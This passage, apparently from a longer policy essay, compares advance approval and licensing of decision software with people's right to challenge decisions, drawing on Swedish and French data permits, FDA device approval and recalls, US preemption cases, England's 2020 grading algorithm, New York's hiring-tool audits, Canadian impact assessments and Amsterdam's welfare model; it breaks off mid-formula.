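Sweden began to require permits for computer files on people in 1973, and until 2018 France's data protection authority had to authorise credit scoring in advance. Both countries have since abandoned these systems, under which people could still complain about their own cases. American law on medical devices and drugs comes closer to replacing individual claims with approval, because approval sometimes bars claims by people a product has injured.

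### Sweden's permits for computer files

The historian Lars Ilshammar recounts that Swedes began to worry about computers in the late 1960s and that the debate peaked over the 1970 census. Parliament responded with the Data Act of 1973, the first national data protection law. From 1 July that year, any person, firm or authority that wanted to keep personal data on a computer had to apply for a permit from a new agency, the Data Inspection Board. The Board granted the permit if it saw no reason to expect an undue intrusion on privacy, and it could attach conditions. Files that the government or Parliament had decided to set up needed no permit, so the 1970 census would probably have been exempt.

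A permit did not protect its holder against claims by the people in the file. They could ask to see their data, the holder had to correct mistakes, and anyone who suffered damage because of an incorrect entry could claim compensation. Under that law, the credit company in the earlier example could not have used its permit as a defence against Martin.

The system could not cope with the number of files. In 1973 mainly large institutions owned computers, but small firms and clubs soon had them too, and the Board spent much of its time on routine applications for files such as customer and membership lists. In 1982 Parliament relaxed the requirement, so that most organisations needed only a general licence, which the Board issued on request, and had to keep an up-to-date list of their own files. They still needed specific permission for sensitive files, such as those on crime or illness. The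 Personal Data Act of 1998, which brought Swedish law into line with an EU directive, replaced the old system.

### France's authorisation for credit scoring

France applied pre-approval to the kind of software that refused Martin. Under its 1978 data protection law, a lender that wanted to score applicants had to declare the system to the regulator, the CNIL, and wait for a receipt before using it. The declaration had to include the score grid, which shows how many points each answer earns. Staff also had to be able to override the score after examining a file by hand, according to the banking magazine Revue Banque.

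A 2004 reform went further by requiring the CNIL's authorisation for systems that could exclude people from a right, a service or a contract when no legislation provided for this. In February 2006 the CNIL decided that this covered credit scores, as Revue Banque reported. CNIL's *Autorisation unique n°AU-005* (2006) described an acceptable system. A lender whose system matched it only had to send in a commitment to comply, and the CNIL did not examine its model individually. Other lenders had to apply for their own authorisation.

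This avoided Sweden's problem with the number of permits, but it turned the permit into a published standard with self-certification, similar to the conformity assessment that the EU's AI Act requires for credit scoring. Individuals also kept a role, because French law let a lender rely on a computer's decision about a contract only if the applicant had a chance to present her side.

The authorisation lost its legal force when the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The CNIL (2026) has replaced it with a recommendation, which it describes as a tool to help lenders comply. Some respondents to the consultation wanted to keep the old authorisation's list of permitted data, arguing that all the data on it were necessary (CNIL, 2026). A fixed list appeals to lenders because without one they must show that they need each item.

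### What the GDPR kept

The GDPR dropped the 1995 EU directive's general requirement that organisations notify regulators of their data processing. According to recital 89, this requirement was costly and had not always improved protection, and regulators should concentrate on processing likely to carry a high risk.

Article 36, *Prior consultation* (2016), kept one form of advance control. An organisation that plans risky processing must first write an impact assessment. Regulators read the article as requiring the organisation to consult them if a high risk would remain after it adopted the safeguards reasonably open to it. The regulator has eight weeks to reply, or fourteen in complex cases. It can give advice or use its other powers, which include banning the processing.

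Organisations rarely consult regulators in advance. Osiej and Czarnecki (2020), in *The requests for prior consultation*, asked European regulators how many requests they had received in roughly the first two years of the GDPR. Finland had 90, Croatia 35, Sweden 30, the United Kingdom 10, Latvia and Iceland five each, and Germany one. Poland's regulator had given no advice, because the few letters it received failed the formal requirements or were ordinary questions. At Finland's rate per head, Germany would have had about 1,360 requests. German data processing can hardly be that much safer, so the difference probably reflects habits and incentives.

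Osiej and Czarnecki suspected that Polish managers were afraid of attracting a fine. The duty to consult is also weak, because a lender has to consult only if it concludes in writing that its own system is still too risky. Almost any lender can add another safeguard to its assessment, and a careless one may never notice the risk. The organisations that most need outside scrutiny are therefore among the least likely to ask for it.

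They also argue that consultation benefits the organisation, since a regulator that has given its opinion is unlikely to object to the same processing later. But an applicant could still sue, because the GDPR gives them a separate right to go to court. Article 36 also allows national legislators to require prior authorisation for tasks in the public interest, including social protection. An EU country could therefore require a permit for benefits software without changing the GDPR.

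### Two routes to market for medical devices

In 1976, after the Dalkon Shield disaster, the US Congress gave the FDA power to control medical devices before sale. About 2.2 million women had used the Shield, a contraceptive device, between 1970 and 1974, and by mid-1975 investigators had linked it to 16 deaths.

The opinions in the US Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008) describe two main routes to market for medical devices. Devices that support life or could cause serious harm are supposed to go through premarket approval. The company submits its studies, a full description of the design and manufacturing methods, and the proposed label. FDA staff spend an average of 1,200 hours on each application and approve the device only if they find a "reasonable assurance" of its safety and effectiveness. After approval, the company needs permission for any change that would affect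 safety or effectiveness.

Under the other route, known as 510(k) clearance, a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market. Congress created this route so that older devices, which it had allowed to stay on sale, would not have an unfair advantage over new competitors. Clearance soon became the normal route. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices and gave full approval to 32.

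The numbers differ because close review takes so much time. Twenty reviewers working 1,600 hours a year could complete about 27 reviews of 1,200 hours each. A regulator that wanted to examine credit models, hiring tools and benefits software as thoroughly would need a much larger staff, or would have to let most systems through on a lighter check. Companies also pay an average of $75 million for full approval and $24 million for clearance, according to a survey of mostly early-stage firms cited in *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025).

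Even a fully approved device can cause harm, because the FDA weighs benefits against risks. The agency once approved a heart pump for children although fewer than half of those who used it survived.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices in the United States have come to market through clearance. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, compared 950 of them with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found that 60 devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these events, covering about 935,000 units.

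Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by this route. About 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year, compared with about 1.2% a year over the next four. The review had missed faults that emerged soon after hospitals began using the products.

Clearance does not require a company to test its device on patients. In the same study, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as the type of manufacturer and the medical specialty. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for about 92% of recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Their products may also be more widely used, which gives people more chances to notice a fault.

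A later study makes the evidence on testing look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 devices, including 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. In a model that accounted for other features, devices with missing information about such studies had a 39% higher risk of recall, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to three and a half times as high. Recalls were more strongly linked to problems in how people used a device, which a reviewer cannot fully observe before launch.

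Ren and colleagues also found that companies had recalled only 14 of 664 standalone software products, against 29 of 239 devices that combined software with hardware. Standalone software is the closest match to a credit model, so its low recall rate could support a licensing scheme, but recalls count only the faults that somebody noticed, and people rarely discover wrong refusals of credit. Both studies mostly concern the lighter route, so they cannot show how many of these faults full approval would have caught.

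### When approval protects the maker

In 1996 a doctor in New York put a balloon catheter into Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The label warned against using it in arteries like Riegel's and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it to ten, and it burst on the fifth inflation. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued the maker, Medtronic, claiming that the company had designed, labelled and made the catheter in a way that broke New York law.

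The catheter had full FDA approval, and the 1976 law forbids states to set safety requirements for a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Medtronic. The Court reasoned that approval sets requirements for a particular device, because the company must then make it almost exactly as the FDA approved it. It held that an award of damages also sets a requirement, because the award implies that the company should have made the device differently. Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, added that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped.

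The Court had reached the opposite result in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a pacemaker with a faulty part. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker for sale after finding it equivalent to an older product, but had never formally reviewed its safety. The federal rules on its manufacture and labelling applied to almost all devices, so a jury would not contradict any specific federal decision, and Lora Lohr could sue.

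The bar in *Riegel* covers claims over matters such as design, testing, manufacture and labelling where they would add to the federal requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*. States may still award damages when a company has broken the FDA's own rules. A similar bar for credit scoring would still let applicants sue a lender that departed from its licence.

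Justice Ginsburg dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop states from running rival approval systems, not to take away injured patients' claims, and she pointed out that the 1976 law gave these patients no federal compensation in exchange. She also quoted a former chief counsel of the FDA, who described approval and liability as separate layers of protection because even thorough regulation can miss a problem. A 2009 bill in Congress to restore the claims did not become law.

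### Drugs, pesticides and the limits of the bar

The law on prescription drugs has no clause barring claims over approved products. Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it reach an artery. The FDA had approved the label, which warned of the danger but did not rule out that method of injection. A jury found the warning inadequate, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to three.

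Wyeth argued that it could not obey both the FDA and the jury. The Court disagreed, because the FDA's rules let a brand-name manufacturer strengthen a warning before seeking approval. In 2006 the FDA had formally adopted the view that its approval of a drug's label gives the maker immunity, as Philipson, Sun and Goldman note, but the Court gave this view no weight. Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court barred similar claims against makers of generic drugs, who must copy the brand-name label and so cannot strengthen it themselves. A patient's right to sue can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand-name drug or a generic.

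In June 2026 the US Supreme Court extended *Riegel* to pesticides in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed a cancer of the lymphatic system. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. Seven of the nine justices held that federal law barred his claim. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that the active ingredient was not likely to cause cancer and had approved the label without a warning, and Monsanto had to use that label. The justices did not divide along the usual ideological lines, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026).

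The majority answered worries about new evidence by pointing to the EPA's continuing powers. Manufacturers must report new information about harm, the agency reviews each pesticide every 15 years, and anyone can petition it to change or cancel a registration and go to court if it refuses. In lending, a similar procedure would let Martin ask the regulator to reconsider the lender's model but would not decide her application.

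Approval bars a later claim only on questions that the regulator has examined. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Court let Texas peanut farmers sue over a weedkiller that damaged their crops, because the EPA reviews pesticides for safety but had not reviewed whether this one worked. In lending, the same reasoning would probably not bar Martin's claim about the false court record, since no regulator would have looked at her file. It would be more likely to bar a claim that the approved model undervalues people from her district. An American-style approval scheme would block challenges to system-level errors, which are already the hardest for a single applicant to prove, and leave many case-level claims open.

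### Michigan's experiment

Michigan protected drug companies more broadly than federal law or any other state did. Under a 1995 statute, a company was not liable for an injury if the FDA had approved the drug and its label and the company had complied with that approval. When Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over its painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks, the statute largely barred people in Michigan from claiming.

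The statute made exceptions for companies that had bribed an official or had withheld or misrepresented information that would have changed the FDA's decision. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that injured people could use the second exception only if the FDA itself had found the deception, because a jury's inquiry would interfere with the agency's work. Another federal appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court split four to four on the question in 2008. While the question remained unsettled, someone in Michigan who suspected that a company had misled the FDA might have to wait for the FDA to establish it.

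Michigan repealed the immunity in 2023. Any law that protects the holder of an AI licence would need a similar exception for fraud, and would have to specify who may prove it. A refused applicant would have difficulty finding out what a company told the regulator several years earlier.

### What happened to safety

If barring claims makes companies careless, approved devices should have become more dangerous after Riegel in 2008. Three studies examine liability and medical devices, but none directly compares injuries from approved devices before and after the ruling.

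In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Lawsuits over devices with full approval fell after the ruling. Devices introduced during and after litigation were less strongly associated with deaths and injuries than earlier ones. This suggests that fewer lawsuits meant less pressure to make safer devices, but Galasso and Luo did not test that inference. But while a case was active, about seven years on average, the company was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product in the same category.

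Companies and doctors seem to have responded to the change. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael 2020) found that after Riegel, approvals in high-risk categories rose relative to those in low-risk ones. Doctors also changed how they treated patients, in a way consistent with liability moving from manufacturers to them.

Rogers studied the reverse change. In the 1990s, the makers of many cleared devices also had substantial protection from lawsuits. When the FDA moved low-risk types, such as ventilator tubing, into its least regulated class, their makers no longer faced the review but lost the protection. Rogers compared these types with similar ones that the FDA had not moved, and found that hospitalisations linked to the moved types fell by 61% to 71%. Deaths may also have fallen, though there were very few to begin with.

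Dropping the review cannot by itself have made the tubing safer, and Rogers attributes most of the improvement to the threat of lawsuits. The gains came mainly from large companies, which have more to lose than small ones that can go bankrupt. In a later round of deregulation, the makers had already lost their protection from lawsuits, and safety did not detectably change. Safety also did not clearly change when the FDA moved riskier devices from full approval to clearance, where companies kept a legal defence.

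These results count against full replacement, but they come from established products. For the first group, the FDA had also used past reports of harm to decide which types to deregulate. Rogers finds that newer types fare worse when the FDA relaxes its controls. The threat of a lawsuit may also influence lenders less than device makers, since a refused applicant has less reason to sue than a patient injured by a burst catheter.

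### A regulator's own algorithm

In 2020, the government cancelled England's summer school exams because of the pandemic, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, itself designed a model to award grades instead. The results mattered most for A-levels, which decide university places. Ofqual consulted the public, received more than 12,000 responses and tested its approach on earlier years' results. The Royal Statistical Society offered two experts as advisers, but they declined to sign a confidentiality agreement they considered too restrictive.

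Teachers sent in the grade they expected each pupil to get, and ranked the pupils in each subject. In larger classes the model used only the ranking. It first worked out what share of the class should get each grade, with a formula that simplifies to

P = C + r(q − p)

Here C is the share of the school's pupils who got the grade in that subject from 2017 to 2019. The term q is the share expected to get it this year, given the pupils' earlier exam results, and p is the same calculation for the pupils of 2017 to 2019. The term r is the proportion of this year's class whose earlier results were available.

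Suppose 20% of a school's chemistry pupils got at least an A in the past. This year's pupils have slightly better earlier results, so q is 25% and p is 22%, and those results are available for 90% of them. P is then 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.03, or 22.7%. In a class of 30, that allows about seven pupils an A. The pupil the teachers ranked eighth will get a lower grade even if she would have earned an A in the exam.

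In classes of about five pupils or fewer, the model kept the teachers' grades, which were usually more generous than its own. In classes of up to about 15, it combined the two. Private schools tend to have small classes, and their share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with two points at comprehensives, the ordinary state secondary schools.

When the A-level results came out on 13 August, the model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, and about 3.5% by two grades or more. Pupils could not appeal directly. Their school could appeal if someone had submitted or used the wrong data, or if its past results were a poor guide, such as when its intake had changed a great deal. It could not appeal on the ground that a particular pupil deserved a higher grade than the model gave, and pupils could not challenge how their teachers had ranked them.

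Shortly before the results, the government promised that pupils could use their practice exam marks on appeal. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. After protests by pupils and threats of legal action, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model on 17 August. Pupils then received the teachers' grade or the model's, whichever was higher.

The model met Ofqual's main aim of keeping national results close to those of 2019. The final grades, by contrast, raised the share of A-level entries with an A or A* from about a quarter to more than a third. But the model used each school's record to set how many good grades its pupils could get, so it was bound to be wrong about some of them, and the rules did not let pupils appeal on that ground. Even ordinary appeals might not have been enough, because examiners could not have reviewed some 280,000 lowered grades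 in the few weeks before university places were filled. Ofqual both designed and regulated the model, so the case is weak evidence of how an independent licensing body would have judged it.

### What constitutions allow

A government that wanted to bar claims against its own approved software would face stricter limits than one that protected private companies. In the United States, one limit is the due process that *Goldberg v. Kelly* guaranteed to welfare recipients. How much procedure it requires depends partly on the kind of question. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that landowners were entitled to a hearing when the city charged each of them for a road according to the benefit to their land. In *Bi-Metallic v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it denied a landowner a hearing when Colorado raised the valuation of all property in Denver by 40%, reasoning that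 a general rule that affects everyone is a matter for politics.

*Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) applies this distinction to something much like an algorithm. The Social Security Administration had adopted a table that used a disability claimant's age, education, work experience and physical ability to determine whether there were jobs she could do. The agency used the table to deny benefits to Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a bad back. The Court allowed the agency to settle in advance, for all claimants, what jobs existed in the economy. But it stressed that each claimant still had a hearing on her own abilities and could present evidence that the table did not fit her case.

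By this reasoning, a state could probably let a regulator's approval settle whether a benefits model is sound in general, but it could not use the approval to refuse a hearing to someone who claims that the office has the wrong income on file. Courts may also want the person to be able to check the calculation. In 2017 a federal judge let Houston teachers take a due process claim to trial because the school district evaluated them with secret software and gave them no meaningful way to verify their scores.

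Due process offers less help against a law that protects companies. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a limit on the nuclear industry's liability for an accident, and noted that Congress had guaranteed compensation for victims in return. Riegel lost even though the device law guaranteed patients no compensation.

European law also restricts full replacement for private lenders. Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone whose rights under EU law have been violated an effective remedy before a court, and Article 79 of the GDPR applies this to claims against any organisation that misuses personal data. So an EU country could not cancel Martin's claim over the false record by issuing the lender a licence. However, in *Ashingdane v. United Kingdom* (1985), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that access to a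 court may be limited if the limits serve a legitimate aim, are proportionate and leave the essence of the right intact. A short deadline could meet this test, but a complete bar on claims about wrong data would have great difficulty meeting it.

The remedy also has to be usable. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered software that screens air passengers' data for signs of terrorism or serious crime. Although EU law authorised the screening and set safeguards for it, the Court held that a passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court, and that the judge must be able to examine those criteria and programs.

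France's Constitutional Council set the most specific limits in June 2018, when it reviewed a law that let public bodies take some decisions by algorithm alone. It approved the law on condition that people can appeal to the administration and that the officials hearing the appeal do not rely exclusively on the algorithm. A judge can then review the decision and demand to know how the algorithm works. A French benefits office could not meet these conditions by showing that a regulator had approved its software.

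## What audits and impact assessments find and miss

Legislators who want to check decision software without the expense of licensing it have mostly turned to audits and impact assessments. The most closely studied audit rule is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores or sorts people for hiring or promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

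### The arithmetic of a bias audit

The auditor sorts past applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For each group, the auditor divides the number the tool selected by the number who applied, which gives the selection rate. Dividing that by the rate of the most successful group gives the impact ratio. Suppose a tool has screened 400 people:

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
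|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.67 |
| White women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.67 |
| Black women | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |

The tool selected 100 of the 200 men and 100 of the 200 women, so the impact ratio for sex is 1. The ratio for race is also 1. The gap appears only when the auditor combines sex and race, as the law requires.

An impact ratio of 0.67 fails the four-fifths rule of thumb that Tutt borrowed for his proposed agency. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer may publish the figure and keep using the tool. It would still risk a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

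If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor counts how many in each group scored above the median. This can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews the 20 highest scorers, and 16 are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25, but the audit does not have to report it.

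### What the ratio says about one applicant

The tool rejected 60 black men in the table. If it had selected black men at the same rate as white men, it would have rejected 40. Even if bias explains the whole gap, the ratio does not show which 20 men were rejected because of it, and any one of the 60 has only a one in three chance of being among them. The ratio also doesn't account for qualifications, so the gap could have a lawful cause.

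Like the hiring standard Tutt proposed, the ratio barely reflects errors that affect every group equally. Even choosing applicants by lottery would produce ratios near 1. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of audits that employers had published, found that some tested invented applicants with randomly generated scores, which reveals nothing about the tool.

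The audit also leaves out disability and age. *Assessing the Assessments*, a 2025 review by Tobin-Miyaji for the privacy group EPIC, describes an Indigenous and Deaf woman who had to take a video interview that used speech recognition. The employer rejected her and advised her to improve her oral communication. Local Law 144 would not have required anyone to test how the software treated deaf people. It also does not give rejected candidates an appeal. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law, such as disability law, requires it.

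### New York's record

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for the published audits as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

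The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including a person's judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether they do any of these things, so two firms can use the same software and only one may need an audit. A firm with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have paid for an audit and kept the result private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since an outsider cannot tell which explanation is true.

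Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. This is the study's only evidence that the law kept a system out of use.

In the audits that employers published, all but nine of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the city's fine for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, because publishing a low ratio can give a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit.

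Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and reported that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because an audit contains many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count toward the 53%.

Their more serious finding concerns missing data. Employers can't make applicants state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked one or the other for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants did not state theirs, the group's true selection rate lies between

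s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower figure assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them, and the upper figure assumes that it selected them all. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The true rate for women could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, so if the men's rate stays at 50%, the ratio could be from 0.53 to 1.2. In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, and 28% if the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones.

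The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so the results an applicant reads may not be specific to the employer she applied to. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to share some of the same results. If one employer sets a much higher pass mark than the rest, the pooled figures will not show how its own applicants fared.

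### The city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement ineffective. The city department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comparison leaves out employers that had not published an audit.

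Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's information line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers obey the law. A preventive rule can also depend on individuals, if the regulator waits for them to report breaches.

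The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why so few people complain, to look for breaches beyond those in complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over soon afterwards. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had more money and staff, a new research division and a declared interest in algorithmic decisions. Other legislators have been less keen on audits. Connecticut's 2026 law on hiring tools, which applies from October 2027, requires employers to notify applicants but not to commission audits. A court hearing a discrimination claim may still consider evidence that the employer tested for bias.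 An earlier version would have made employers give rejected applicants the main reasons, but legislators removed that requirement too.

### Who writes impact assessments, and who reads them

Canada has the longest-running national requirement for impact assessments of government software. Since April 2020, its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put a system into use, and to publish the result. The department's own staff complete the assessment, an online questionnaire of about a hundred questions.

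The answers produce a percentage score that places the system on one of four levels. Software may make the decision alone at the two lower levels, which cover scores up to 50%. A person must make the final decision at the two higher levels, and a system at the highest level also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. The directive amounts to pre-approval for that small category, although the ministers are approving their own government's software.

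A department that reports strong safeguards can have 15% taken off its score. A benefits system that scores 55%, just inside the third level, would then drop below 50%, and the department would no longer need a person to decide each case. The safeguards may justify this, but the department that wants the software is the one reporting them. An outside expert must review any system at the second level or above.

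The directive does not treat the assessment as a substitute for contestation. Departments must explain their decisions and tell people how to challenge them.

Compliance is hard to measure, for much the same reason as in New York. In April 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University published a list of about 300 automated tools in the federal government. The Canadian Press reported at the time that the government had published only about twenty assessments. Many of the 300 tools do not make or support decisions about individuals, and some are older than the directive, so the proper number of assessments is somewhere between the two figures. Departments have some influence over which tools count. The immigration department says that Chinook, a spreadsheet tool its officers use to process visa applications in bulk, neither makes nor recommends decisions, which would put it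 outside the directive.

The public record shows no Canadian system that an assessment stopped, but it would be unlikely to show one. A department that dropped a plan after a bad score would have nothing to launch and so no assessment to publish.

American assessments are usually less visible. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI before using it and to stop using systems that fell short, but an agency's own chief AI officer can waive the requirements. New York City has trouble listing the software to assess. City & State (2026) reported that the city relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use, although the city says its latest annual report listed a record number of tools.

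Under California's new regulations, businesses write their own risk assessments. From April 2028 they must send the state privacy agency a summary and a signed statement that they have done the assessments, but the agency sees a full assessment only if it asks for one. An early draft would have prohibited a business from processing data if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits, but the final version only describes this as the goal of the assessment. Tobin-Miyaji called the May 2025 draft "diluted". The EPIC review recommends that businesses complete assessments before launch and routinely submit them to regulators, with independent experts involved and the results made public. It identifies trade secrecy as a growing obstacle to publication.

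The same review gives an example of what outside testing can add. Epic Systems, a health software company unconnected with the privacy group, sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported that the program scored 76% to 83% on a common measure of predictive accuracy. A later study of about 27,000 patients found a score of 63% on the same measure, and the program had missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. A regulator that read only the company's assessment would have seen the higher figures.

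### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam thoroughly tested Smart Check, software meant to pick out welfare applications that caseworkers should investigate for errors or fraud, and then abandoned it. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Dutch officials had reason to be careful, because the national tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families, many of them with immigrant backgrounds, of childcare benefit fraud.

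The developers trained the model on past investigations, leaving out nationality, sex and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin. They then compared how often the model wrongly flagged people from different groups, and found that it still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background too often. They gave some of the past cases more weight in training, and the difference largely disappeared when they tested the model again on old files.

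In 2023 the city tested the corrected model for about three months on some 1,600 real applications. The bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged too many Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly half a million euros.

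This is the best evidence here that checking a system in advance can protect people, and none of the applicants had to complain. But the model had passed its test on old files, and only live use revealed the problem. A licensing authority that ruled on the documents would probably have approved it. The city was also free to stop. It had no product to sell, and the councillor in charge had promised that the model would be fair. A vendor with the same results would have had a reason to adjust the weights and try again.

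After the pilot, caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate. The figures show only that the software did not improve on the caseworkers enough to justify replacing them, not that the caseworkers treated every group fairly. Even a successful pilot would have left some applicants facing investigations they did not deserve, and they could not have learned this from the statistics.

### Quality review and appeals on the same decisions

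Only one of these studies compares an institution's own checks with individual appeals on the same decisions. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals rules on claims for disability and other benefits, and a veteran who loses can take the case to a specialised federal court. From 2003 to 2016 the Board also ran an internal quality review similar to what Mashaw had called for in the 1970s. The Board selected about 5% of its judges' draft decisions at random for staff lawyers to read. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out.

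Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues published a statistical analysis of the programme in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), using internal records on nearly 600,000 cases, and examined the programme again in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020). The Board chose drafts for review at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed decisions were otherwise alike, and any difference in their later outcomes should be due to the review. They found no appreciable difference in how often veterans appealed the decisions or how often the court overturned them.

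The Board was meanwhile reporting that well over 90% of its decisions were accurate, while the court found fault with roughly three in four of those that reached it. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because veterans may be more likely to appeal faulty decisions. Suppose the Board issues 50,000 decisions and 6% of them, or 3,000, are faulty. If veterans appeal 4,000, including every faulty one, the court will send back 75% even though 94% of the Board's decisions were accurate. The random comparison is much stronger evidence, because fewer of the reviewed decisions should have been sent back if the lawyers had been catching the errors that the court objected to.

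Others judged the Board by its accuracy rate, which fell with every error the lawyers recorded, and the lawyers applied a more forgiving standard than the court did. Ames and colleagues conclude that the programme probably failed by design, because keeping the accuracy score high conflicted with correcting errors.

The study is limited as evidence about software because the Board's judges are people. The comparison also measures only how review affected the cases reviewed. If the lawyers' notes taught judges to write better decisions in general, the unreviewed cases would have improved too, and the comparison would miss that effect. Court rulings are an imperfect measure as well, because the court often orders the Board to decide again, and the veteran may lose a second time.

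Still, the result is strong evidence against replacing appeals with an institution's own quality figures. The Board's review had much of what reformers ask for, including random sampling, full-time legal staff and a chance to correct errors before they did harm. Nobody could have told from its accuracy rate that the review was failing, and the researchers found out because veterans had kept appealing.

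### Auditing one decision at a time

A recent proposal tries to get from the group figure to the individual. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, runs each application through the hiring tool twice. The second time, the auditor changes the applicant's protected characteristics, and any close stand-ins for them, to those of the better-treated group and leaves the qualifications alone. If x is the real application, x′ the altered one and s the tool's score, the shift is

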